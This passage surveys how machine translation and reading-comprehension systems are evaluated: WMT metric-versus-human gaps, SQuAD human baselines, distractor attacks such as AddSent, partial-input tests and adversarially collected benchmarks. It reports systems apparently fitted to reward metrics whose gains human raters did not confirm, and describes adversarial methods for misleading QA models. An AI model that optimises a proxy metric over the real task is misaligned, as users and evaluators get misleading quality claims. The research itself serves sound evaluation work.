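Shy ranked first on automatic metrics in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Human raters scored 16 of the pairs. They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group of machine systems in 14 of them, and Shy in three: Czech–Ukrainian, English–Italian and English–Korean. Shy was still a strong system, since raters placed it among the best seven machines in all but two pairs, Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri, where it scored 3.2 and 1.7 out of 100.

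Bhojpuri and Maasai were scored with only one metric, chrF++, an overlap metric that was not among Shy's rewards. Shy came 21st of 35 systems on chrF++ in Bhojpuri, which fits the view that its other first places came partly from training on the metrics. But in Maasai it came first on chrF++ too, while the human raters put four other machines ahead of it. Direct training on the metric can't explain that result. The human scores for Maasai were so low that the chrF++ ranking was probably among systems that all failed.

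### English to Egyptian Arabic

The automatic and human results differed most for Egyptian Arabic. Higher is better in every column of the table except AutoRank, where lower is better and the winner gets 1.0.

| System | XCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | AutoRank | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Command A, tuned for the competition | 0.311 | −7.0 | 75.4 | 4.1 | 34.6 |
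| GPT-4.1 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 84.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 0.238 | −8.5 | 80.0 | 8.6 | 74.0 |
| Command R7B | 0.248 | −8.8 | 59.0 | 11.6 | 3.7 |

Kocmi and colleagues attribute the low scores to output in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. Many learned metrics receive no information about the target language, so they are likely to miss output in the wrong variety.

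Shy's low human score of 3.2 is probably almost entirely due to its use of the wrong variety of Arabic. Nine systems scored below 4, including general-purpose models such as Command R7B that the organisers had added for comparison. The raters treated the standard variety as a failure to do what was asked, but Egyptians learn it at school and many would understand an accurate translation in it, so the score doesn't mean that Shy's Arabic was unreadable.

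The choice of variety doesn't explain why Shy came first in the automatic ranking, since Command R7B got a similarly low human score but an AutoRank of 11.6. Shy may have written better standard Arabic, or its training may have fitted it to the metrics. The learned metrics scored Shy well above GPT-4.1, while the two model judges, whose instructions named the target language, scored GPT-4.1 higher. One of those judges was GPT-4.1 itself, but the other, Command A, also scored GPT-4.1 higher. The gap between the two systems was only 9 points with GPT-4.1 as judge, compared with 74 points from the human raters.

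Optimising for metrics could also have caused the mistake, since training doesn't push a system to write Egyptian Arabic if the reward doesn't depend on the variety. The two versions of Command A fit this explanation. One team gave the model extra preference training and used MBR to select its outputs. Its AutoRank improved from 8.6 to 4.1, but its human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6.

Selection alone can produce the same kind of error. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) discovered this by accident in *In the Blind*. They wanted machine translations good enough to serve as references for the 2026 competition, so they generated up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents with seven models and used two learned metrics to choose among them. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language, but nine were correct Indonesian that it mistook for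 Malay, leaving 145 real errors. For Kazakh, the chosen translation was in the wrong language for 54 of 198 documents, nearly always Russian.

Kanojia and colleagues solved this by lowering a candidate's score whenever the program detected the wrong language. After that, the program flagged none of the chosen translations. But evaluators can add such a penalty only for errors they already know about.

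Their results also suggest that learned metrics are least reliable for choosing among good translations, where selection depends on them most. On 1,409 of the best human-rated translations from 2025, MetricX scores correlated with human ratings at 0.50, xCOMET at 0.17 and CometKiwi, another learned metric, at 0.07. These metrics could separate usable translations from broken ones, but xCOMET and CometKiwi were of little help in ranking the good ones.

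### Gains that human raters confirmed

Training on metrics may still have made Shy better. The competition has a separate class for systems with openly available weights and at most 20 billion parameters, and Shy was the best of these in 10 language pairs. Some of the systems it beat were twice its size. In the second look at 40 Serbian documents, 15 translations had no errors. Gemini wrote seven of them, Shy five and the human translators three.

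Command A gives a closer comparison, because both versions started from the same model and raters scored both in eight language pairs. The tuned version had the better AutoRank in all eight but the higher human score in only six, so an evaluator who looked only at AutoRank would have missed two declines. For English to Czech, the human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6. It fell slightly for Czech to German, from 86.8 to 85.6, and fell sharply in Egyptian Arabic.

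Neither case isolates the effect of the metrics. Shy's developers also trained it on example translations, some of them synthetic, and on preferences between translations. The team behind the tuned Command A changed both how they trained the model and how they selected its outputs. To separate the causes, developers would have to train two copies of one model on the same data, add the metric reward to only one, and have people rate the translations from both. Pombal and colleagues report a shortage of the human ratings that such studies need.

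### Human ratings for every system in 2026

For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate every system except obviously broken ones. In 2025, AutoRank scores had determined which systems reached the raters, so a system with an inflated score could take a better one's place. The organisers also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. They switched to contrastive evaluation, in which one rater judges several translations of the same text together, so differences in strictness between raters should have less effect.

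Collecting the same number of ratings for every system would be expensive, and much of the money would go to rating weak systems. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the number of ratings each system gets as results come in. Raters first score a few texts from every system. After that, the chance that a system gets the next rating is proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With 40 systems, the leader would get about 23% of these later ratings and the last system about 0.6%.

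Some systems will happen to get easier texts than others. To correct for this, the method estimates each text's difficulty along with each system's quality, and predicts the missing scores. In simulations with translation data, it ranked the top systems better than splitting the same number of ratings equally. But its scores for the lower systems are less precise, which matters to a buyer considering a cheap system in the middle of the list.

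The organisers presented their results in October 2026 in a paper subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. A companion paper compared automatic metrics with human ratings on eight language pairs. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on newer translation models, quotes the companion paper's results. When ranking whole systems, agreement with the raters was 0.924 for a judge based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 0.890 for chrF and only 0.822 for XCOMET-XXL, which had supplied part of Shy's reward a year earlier. Training on such metrics may have contributed to XCOMET-XXL's lower agreement, but so may the new texts and languages.

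Many developers now use language models to judge translations instead. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge, on the grounds that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation. But developers can optimise for these judges too. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition entry that uses language models to decide which of two candidate translations is better.

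The Hunyuan team built its own judge, TransRubric, "both to measure progress and to guide model development", the double use that Pombal and colleagues warn about. TransRubric averages the scores of two language models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When the team compared translation systems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first under TransRubric, about 2 points ahead of the next system, but fourth under a judge based on a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may have deserved first place, but the TransRubric ranking is weak evidence for that because the model helped score its own translations.

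## Reading comprehension: experiments that change the test

A program can score answers to reading questions far more easily than translations, because a question about a paragraph often has one short answer, while a sentence has many good translations. It is harder to tell whether a system that gives the right answer understood the paragraph. Researchers have investigated this by adding a sentence to the paragraph, taking the paragraph away, or writing new questions about other kinds of text. If a system's score then falls much further than a careful reader's would, the original score reflected something other than reading.

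### Questions with answers in the text

Most of these experiments use the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *SQuAD*. They paid crowd workers $9 an hour to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and write up to five questions about each paragraph in roughly four minutes. The workers highlighted each answer in the paragraph, so every answer is a run of words from the text. A program can often answer a question that repeats the paragraph's wording just by matching words, so the interface blocked copying and displayed a reminder to use original wording. The workers produced 107,785 questions. Developers can download the training and development sets, but they must upload a system to have it scored on the private test set.

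At least two more workers answered each development and test question, which gives it three or more reference answers. Exact match is the share of a system's answers that are identical to one of the references, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

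F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". Scoring ignores "the", so the reference has four words. Both words of the answer match, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match is 0. If another worker had highlighted only "monsoon trough", both F1 and exact match would be 1, because each answer is compared with the reference it matches best. The final F1 is averaged over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. Like word overlap in translation, F1 can give an answer with the wrong dose a higher score than a correct but shorter one.

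### The human score that systems passed in 2018

To estimate human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers. On the test set, people scored 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1. In most mismatches, as in the monsoon example, people agreed on the answer but highlighted different amounts of text. Researchers later used higher human scores, 82.304 for exact match and 91.221 for F1, which appear in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020).

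In January 2018, Alibaba announced a score of 82.44 and Microsoft a score of 82.650, and Fortune ran the story under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The test set has 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's system beat the human score by 13 questions. The comparison was for exact match, as Alibaba's news site, Alizila, specified in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*. Exact match suits a trained system, which can learn from more than 80,000 examples how much text the workers tended to highlight, while the workers got no feedback.

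In *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact rejected the headlines. Asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker had answered "Edinburgh" and two had answered "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score although nobody had misread anything. The recommended pace was 24 seconds per question, and workers were paid about six cents for each. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher, told journalists that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities.

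Other researchers got very different human scores. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, using a different method. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues practised on 500 of the questions, comparing their answers with the references, then answered about 1,000 others and scored 95.1. A system with an F1 of 88 would therefore be about 7 points above human level by the first estimate and about 7 points below it by the second.

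### Adding a sentence that does not answer the question

The year before these headlines, Jia and Liang (2017) showed in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that one irrelevant sentence could easily mislead such systems. In one example, a paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A strong system answered correctly until Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph. It then answered "Jeff Dean".

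Their main procedure, AddSent, produces such sentences in four steps:

1. A program changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
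3. About 50 grammar rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the correct answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving version on the system and keeps the one that causes the worst answer. If none survives, the paragraph stays as it was. On 1,000 questions from the development set, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang had used only four of these systems while designing the attack. Of the wrong answers those four gave to questions they had previously answered correctly, 96.6% came from the added sentence.

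A fall like this would mean little if the added sentences confused people too, so Jia and Liang gave the same material to crowd workers and took the majority of three answers. They also tested a milder version that adds one approved sentence at random, without checking which sentence lowers performance the most.

| F1 | Original paragraph | One random distractor | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
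| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Sixteen systems, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because people who get up to five attempts at a question are likely to make at least one mistake whatever the paragraph says. Only 27.3% of their new errors came from the added sentence. With a single random distractor, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost 28.8.

Even if nobody writes paragraphs like this, the experiment gives evidence that, on ordinary paragraphs, the systems found their answers largely by looking for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. One system answered correctly despite the distractor more often when the question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph. Such a match occurred in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. Ordinary documents can also contain distractors, as when a discharge note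 gives doses for two similar medicines.

### What training on distractors repaired

Jia and Liang also retrained one system, BiDAF, on the usual examples plus copies with uncorrected distractors from the first three steps. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary paragraphs fell by less than a point. Most of the gain disappeared when they put the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and changed the list of fake answers, so that "Jeff Dean", for example, became "Charles Babbage". The retrained system then scored 39.2, against 34.3 for a version without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid a few familiar names.

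In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) found the same pattern with ELECTRA-Small, a newer and very small language model, and distractors written by GPT-3.5. One distractor at the end of the paragraph cut the model's F1 from 83.9 to about 29. After training on such paragraphs, the model scored 84.2 on them, but only 34.4 with two distractors and 24.1 with one at the start. When trained with four or five distractors per paragraph, it scored above 75 with zero to five distractors at the end and above 70 with two to five at the start. It still scored below 40 with exactly one at the start, which Marcus could not explain.

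ELECTRA-base, a larger version of the model, was less vulnerable from the outset. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report that its exact match score fell from 85.5 on ordinary questions to 68.9 on AddSent. After further training with distractors, it scored 90.7 and 89.9, which they present as nearly closing the gap. But their training mix included 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, exactly the number in the development set they used for testing. If these are the same questions, the model had seen the answers during training, and the result is weak evidence that the weakness is gone.

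### Reasoning models with distracting context

Most people now use general language models, which often receive long inputs such as search results and earlier conversation. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The eleven datasets covered questions about retrieved documents, mathematics and science problems, social bias and tool use. The models got each problem alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat, or with a "hard negative", a text that a language model had written to look relevant without helping.

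| Average score | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

These averages exaggerate the falls somewhat because Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most influence. The smallest DeepSeek model's average falls by 81% with hard negatives, largely because one tool-use score drops from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the fall would be 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be 29% instead of 38%.

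The effect also varies greatly by task and model. On MultihopRAG, where a model has to combine information from several documents, hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77.0 to 72.4. On competition mathematics, Gemini lost less than five points, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost almost 35. All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The evaluation didn't test people, so it doesn't show how much the same texts would mislead them.

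Lee and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it for correct answers and for picking out the useful material. Its average score with hard negatives rose from 24.6 to 33.4. But they generated the training and test distractors by the same procedure so, as with BiDAF, the gain may not extend to other kinds of distractors.

### Removing the passage or the question

A reading test should be nearly impossible for someone who sees only the questions. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) checked whether this was true of popular datasets. They made a passage-only version by pairing passages with randomly chosen questions. For the question-only version, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. They then trained and tested existing systems on both versions.

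| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news articles | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |

In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences of a story and chooses the word missing from the next sentence from ten options. When the missing word was a verb or preposition, the system did slightly better without the story. On one task in bAbI, a set of artificial reading tasks, a system scored 91% without the passage and 93% with it.

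A high score on partial input points to a flaw in the test, not the system. On that bAbI task, a system that understood every passage and a system that ignored them all could both score above 90%, so their scores wouldn't show which one understood. Kaushik and Lipton therefore want dataset makers to publish these partial scores alongside the full ones. Dataset makers may have little reason to, since a paper that reveals such a flaw could be harder to publish.

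A low score on partial input is weaker evidence. Systems score low on SQuAD when given only the question or only the passage, and Kaushik and Lipton call the dataset unusually carefully designed. But a system that only matches words between the question and the passage also needs both, and Jia and Liang's distractors had already shown that systems relied heavily on such matches.

### Biomedical questions without the evidence

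Partial-input tests of large language models are harder to interpret, because a model may have learned the answer during training. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies passages from research papers as evidence. They removed the passages and measured how much of each model's performance remained.

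Accuracy would have been misleading, because most of the models drifted towards "yes" when the evidence got worse. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead used the AUC, which is the chance that a model rates "yes" as more likely for a random question whose answer is yes than for one whose answer is no. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of above-chance performance that a model keeps is

R = 100 × (score without evidence − chance) / (score with evidence − chance).

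If a model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.86, for example, R would be 100 × 0.36 / 0.45, or 80%. The actual values of R ranged from 64% for OLMo 3 7B to 89% for GPT-4o.

The most likely explanation is that the models used prior knowledge of biomedicine. They don't seem to have relied on shortcuts, which are patterns in the wording that give the answer away. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the questions got 64.5% right on recent test sets, while always giving the more common answer would have got 64.9%, although a simple classifier can miss subtle cues. The models also didn't seem to have memorised the benchmark, since they kept about as much of their performance on related factual questions written after their training as on older ones.

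MNLI is a benchmark in which a system decides whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote its contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never", so the second sentence alone gives a clue that a system can use as a shortcut. To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new sentence pairs, some in MNLI's style and some without such clues. After they deleted all the nouns, eight language models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the others. When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed "not" and "never", the models kept more of that performance on the pairs without clues. However, the models got 93–98% of those pairs right when the sentences were intact, so they did not need the clues.

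Whether prior knowledge is a flaw depends on the goal. If a doctor asks a general medical question, a correct answer is just as useful when it comes from the model's training. But answers about one patient's record must match that record, even when the patient takes an unusual dose. BioASQ can't test this when its evidence only confirms what the model learned in training. Passages whose facts differ from common knowledge would be a better test.

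### New questions for old systems

Many people also suspect that developers gradually fit their systems to the particular questions in a fixed test. Even if nobody trains on the test set, hundreds of small decisions about which version to keep can favour systems that happen to suit it. Miller and colleagues checked this by repeating SQuAD's original procedure, with the same instructions and interface, to produce new questions about other Wikipedia articles. They ran more than 100 previously submitted systems on these questions and on three further sets, drawn from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

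| F1 | Original test | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews | Rank, original and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (the researchers) | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 | – |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 | 1 and 5 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 2 and 2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 8 and 8 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 | 45 and 43 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 93 and 95 |

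Scores on the new Wikipedia questions differed from scores on the original ones by only about 1.5 points on average. The best systems lost 2.7 points, but so did the people who took the test, and they can't have overfitted to the old questions, so the new ones were probably a little harder or less clear. Each extra point on the old test went with about 0.92 points on the new one, all the way up the ranking. If developers had been fitting their systems to the old questions, the later gains should have shrunk on the new ones.

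This is good evidence that a fixed test can stay useful through years of competition. It applies less directly to current language models, whose training data may contain public test questions with their answers. SQuAD kept its test set private but published its development set, and three systems trained on the development set scored conspicuously better on it than on the test set.

Other kinds of text caused much larger drops in scores. The systems lost an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while people lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Miller and colleagues found that differences in answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required explained little of this. Differences in answer type, for example, predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points on Reddit. One system trained on more datasets did better on Reddit and Amazon than every system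 trained on SQuAD alone, but many others were hardly more robust than the SQuAD-only systems.

### Stable rankings and unstable scores

Every system scored lower on Amazon reviews than on SQuAD, but systems that did better on SQuAD nearly always did better on the reviews too. A researcher comparing two designs can therefore learn a lot from SQuAD's Wikipedia questions alone. But a company that wants software to answer questions about its product reviews needs to know the score on reviews, which SQuAD would overstate by 9 to 21 points for the systems in the table.

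The ranking is also less reliable among systems with similar scores. As in the early tests of BLEU, the correlation is strong partly because the systems differ so widely, here by more than 40 points. XLNet scored 0.2 points higher than XLNet-123 on SQuAD but 4 points lower on Amazon. On the New York Times, XLNet's F1 fell by nearly 10 points and its exact match by 40, far more than for similar systems, and Miller and colleagues could not explain the drop.

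Distractors alter the ranking of systems more than a change of topic does. When Miller and colleagues tested their systems on AddSent, the original scores accounted for 73% of the variation in the new ones, compared with 89% for the Amazon questions and 99% for the new Wikipedia questions. Among Jia and Liang's sixteen systems, one rose from fifteenth place to eighth and another fell from second to tenth. The ranking of Lee and colleagues' seven reasoning models changed less. With hard negatives, gpt-oss-120b moved from third place to first and the other six kept their order, although every model's average score fell by at least 30%.

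### Saying what a reader should understand

These experiments can show that a score depends on the wrong things, but they don't specify what a system should take from a text. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that researchers should define that first. Researchers had mostly responded to high scores by making questions harder, for example by requiring several steps of reasoning or by keeping only questions that an existing system got wrong. Dunietz and colleagues compare this to trying to become a sprinter by copying whatever exercises in the gym look hard. A question's difficulty is a poor guide to its usefulness, because an application may depend on facts so obvious that question writers don't think to ask about them.

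For stories, they propose asking about four things:

- where people and objects are at each point,
- what happens and in what order,
- how one event causes another,
- why the characters act as they do.

In their example, it is raining, Allie arrives, and Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs back inside. A system should be able to say where Rover is at the end, and why he went in instead of staying out. The full explanation is that he was getting wet, going inside would stop this, and most dogs dislike being rained on. SQuAD could not test for this explanation, because its answers must be words from the passage and the story never mentions what dogs like.

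Dunietz and colleagues prefer invented stories because a system can't already know what happens in them, which avoids the difficulty with the biomedical questions. A good answer still requires general knowledge, such as how dogs feel about rain, but it also requires knowledge of the story's events. Dunietz and colleagues intend the four kinds of question as a minimum, and leave out, for example, a story's message.

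This criterion is much broader than SQuAD's but harder to score. Dunietz and colleagues suggest that trained annotators could write detailed reference answers for each story, or that untrained people could rank different systems' answers. They do not claim to have solved the scoring problem.

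## Test sets built from examples that current systems fail

When the best systems all score near the top of a test, it can no longer distinguish them. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but takes far more test questions to detect. They estimate about a hundred times as many, though the figure is closer to ten times if the two systems being compared disagree less often as both improve. Many researchers have therefore built tests only from examples that an existing system gets wrong.

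### Writing questions against a model

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, applied this method to reading comprehension, using passages from SQuAD:

1. A crowd worker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer.
2. A model answers the same question.
3. A program computes the F1 between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model has won and the worker tries another question.
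4. Otherwise the question is kept, and for the test questions up to three other workers check that people can answer it.

With the low threshold, a worker does not win just because the model wrote "New York City" instead of "New York". Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure with three models of increasing strength and collected 12,000 questions with each.

| Model in the loop | Its F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat it | Human F1 on the new test |
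|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 73.7 |

The method changed the kind of question people wrote. In a sample of 100 SQuAD questions, 57 had an answer that the passage stated almost word for word, compared with only 8 in 100 questions written to defeat BiDAF. More of the new questions required background knowledge or facts from several sentences, so systems gained much less from matching words, a shortcut that inserted distractors had exposed.

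The questions also became harder for people. For 12% to 17% of the questions checked, no other worker could reproduce the writer's answer, and Bartolo and colleagues removed those questions from the tests.

Tests of this kind can quickly lose their difficulty. After training on SQuAD and all three new datasets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the questions written to defeat BiDAF, not far below the human score of 78.5.

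In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed repeating the procedure indefinitely. After each round, developers train a stronger model, partly on the examples collected so far, and people then try to fool that model. Their platform, Dynabench, began with four tasks, including question answering and hate speech detection. It also reports an error rate, which is the share of the examples people wrote that fooled the model and that other people confirmed as errors. This was 34% for question answering and 44% for hate speech. People can keep looking for new errors after a fixed test would have become too easy. But the error rate also depends on their skill and what the interface lets them do, and Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing it across tasks.

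### When different errors look like fewer errors

Bowman and Dahl object that collecting examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They worry mainly that a new model can score higher on such a test by making different errors from the model used to select the examples, even if it makes just as many.

Suppose the opponent gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and those 20 become the test. Model X also gets 20 of the 100 wrong, but only 5 of them are among the opponent's 20. Model Y gets 12 wrong, all among those same 20.

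| | Correct on all 100 questions | Correct on the 20 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 80% | 0% |
| Model X | 80% | 75% |
| Model Y | 88% | 40% |

Y is the best of the three, but X easily scores highest on the test. Bowman and Dahl add that the test loses coverage. If the system used to select the questions handles dates well, the test will include few questions about dates, and a later model could get worse at dates without losing points.

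Bartolo and colleagues' results suggest that some of these questions are hard only for one trained copy of a model. They retrained each model that the questions were written against, using the same data and changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original BERT had an exact match score of 0 on the questions written against it, because only questions it failed were kept. The retrained copies averaged 18.9, so most of the questions stayed hard.

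Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the objection more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered existing datasets instead of having people write new examples. A program trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of a dataset, then removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right. They did this for each of 18 models on four datasets, then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples.

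On MNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. On the examples left after filtering with the strongest opponent, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The ranking changed with the choice of opponent, partly because the filtered scores were so close that a few examples could move a model several places. On two sets of commonsense questions, models that scored higher on the full set still tended to rank higher after filtering.

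Models did disproportionately badly on test sets filtered with their own base model. Nearly all of these models fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. This is direct evidence for Bowman and Dahl's objection. The filtering also favoured examples whose original annotators had disagreed about the right answer, especially when the model used for filtering was stronger. Some of these may be truly difficult, but others are ambiguous or mislabelled, and a model that "fails" them may have given a reasonable answer.

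There is less evidence on examples written by people. Phang and colleagues also looked at ANLI, a dataset for the same task as MNLI. People wrote its examples in three rounds, trying to make a model fail. RoBERTa, the model used in the last two rounds, scored clearly below chance on them, while most other models scored near chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better. Only two of the models tested had been used this way to build such datasets, and Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the results.

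### A randomised study of question writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, isolated how trying to fool a model changes the questions people write. They randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups that wrote questions about the same pool of Wikipedia passages. One group could earn a bonus for fooling BERT, another could earn a bonus for fooling ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model involved.

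In samples of 1,130 questions, those written without a model included 148 "when" questions and 220 "who" questions, while those that fooled BERT included only 50 and 159. The workers had apparently noticed that BERT was good at dates and names. Bowman and Dahl predicted this loss of coverage.

Most of the study concerns training data, so its evidence about test sets is indirect. Models trained on questions written to fool a model usually did better on other tests built the same way, but often did worse on other kinds of tests. On 9 of 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions written to fool it. The two kinds of question apparently require somewhat different skills, so progress on one may not carry over to the other.

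### Several opponents and several rounds

Kiela and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They suggest using several different models as opponents, so that a question is kept only if it exposes a weakness the models share. They would also keep the earlier rounds and any good ordinary test in the evaluation, which would catch a model that had become worse at dates. Phang and colleagues agree that using several opponents could make the test fairer, but they don't agree that it would solve the problem of ambiguous examples, which every opponent they tried had selected.

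Repeated rounds may also make the test set somewhat less narrow, because each round targets a new model with different weaknesses. In Dynabench's hate speech task, the model trained over four rounds scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's developers had tested. This result supports using the method to improve models, but doesn't directly support using it to rank them.

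To rank systems, Bowman and Dahl suggest a competition in which people try to fool each one and evaluators compare how hard each was to fool. Every system would face questions aimed at its own weaknesses, so none would gain an advantage merely by being different from another. They would hold these competitions only occasionally and use an ordinary benchmark in between.

Examples that fool current models take extra work to collect, so they cost more. Kiela and colleagues put the price of an ANLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for validated examples in two ordinary datasets for the same task. The price tends to rise in later rounds, when the models are stronger and harder to fool.

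### The Last Translation Benchmark

The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to translation by having people write down what would count as a failure. The first version, which includes contributions accepted before September 1, 2026, has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. Most are short texts, and about 5% include images, audio or video.

A contributor enters an input and a correct translation, then sees translations from up to ten systems. The contributor looks for errors and writes one or more rules that a good translation must satisfy. A language model checks each translation against each rule. The contributor can submit the example only if their own translation passes every rule and at most two of the systems' translations do. Another contributor who knows both languages then reviews the example, checking that the errors matter and that an expert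 translator could have avoided them. Contributors needed about ten attempts for each valid example.

In one example, the task is to translate "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. Two people who share a men's record are presumably men, so the human translator chose "zdravotníci", a masculine word for health workers. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used forms of "sestra" and failed the example's rule, which is that the word for "nurse" should not be "sestra" or anything similar because it implies that the nurses are women.

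With the rule, a model judge only has to check for a feminine noun. It doesn't have to work out from the record that the nurses are men, which is the step the translation systems missed. A model can therefore grade a sentence that it would have translated wrongly itself. But the rule covers only the noun, so a translation with the right noun would pass even if it turned 100 metres into 200.

Zouhar and colleagues also gave the translation systems the rules. The average share of examples they passed rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. When the systems had to write their own rules first, it rose only to 13.0%. So the systems could usually produce a good translation when given the rules, but they seldom identified the difficulty themselves.

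The same result means systems could easily do well on the benchmark if the rules leak into training data. Zouhar and colleagues ask developers not to train on the benchmark and plan to keep releasing new examples.

### How current systems score

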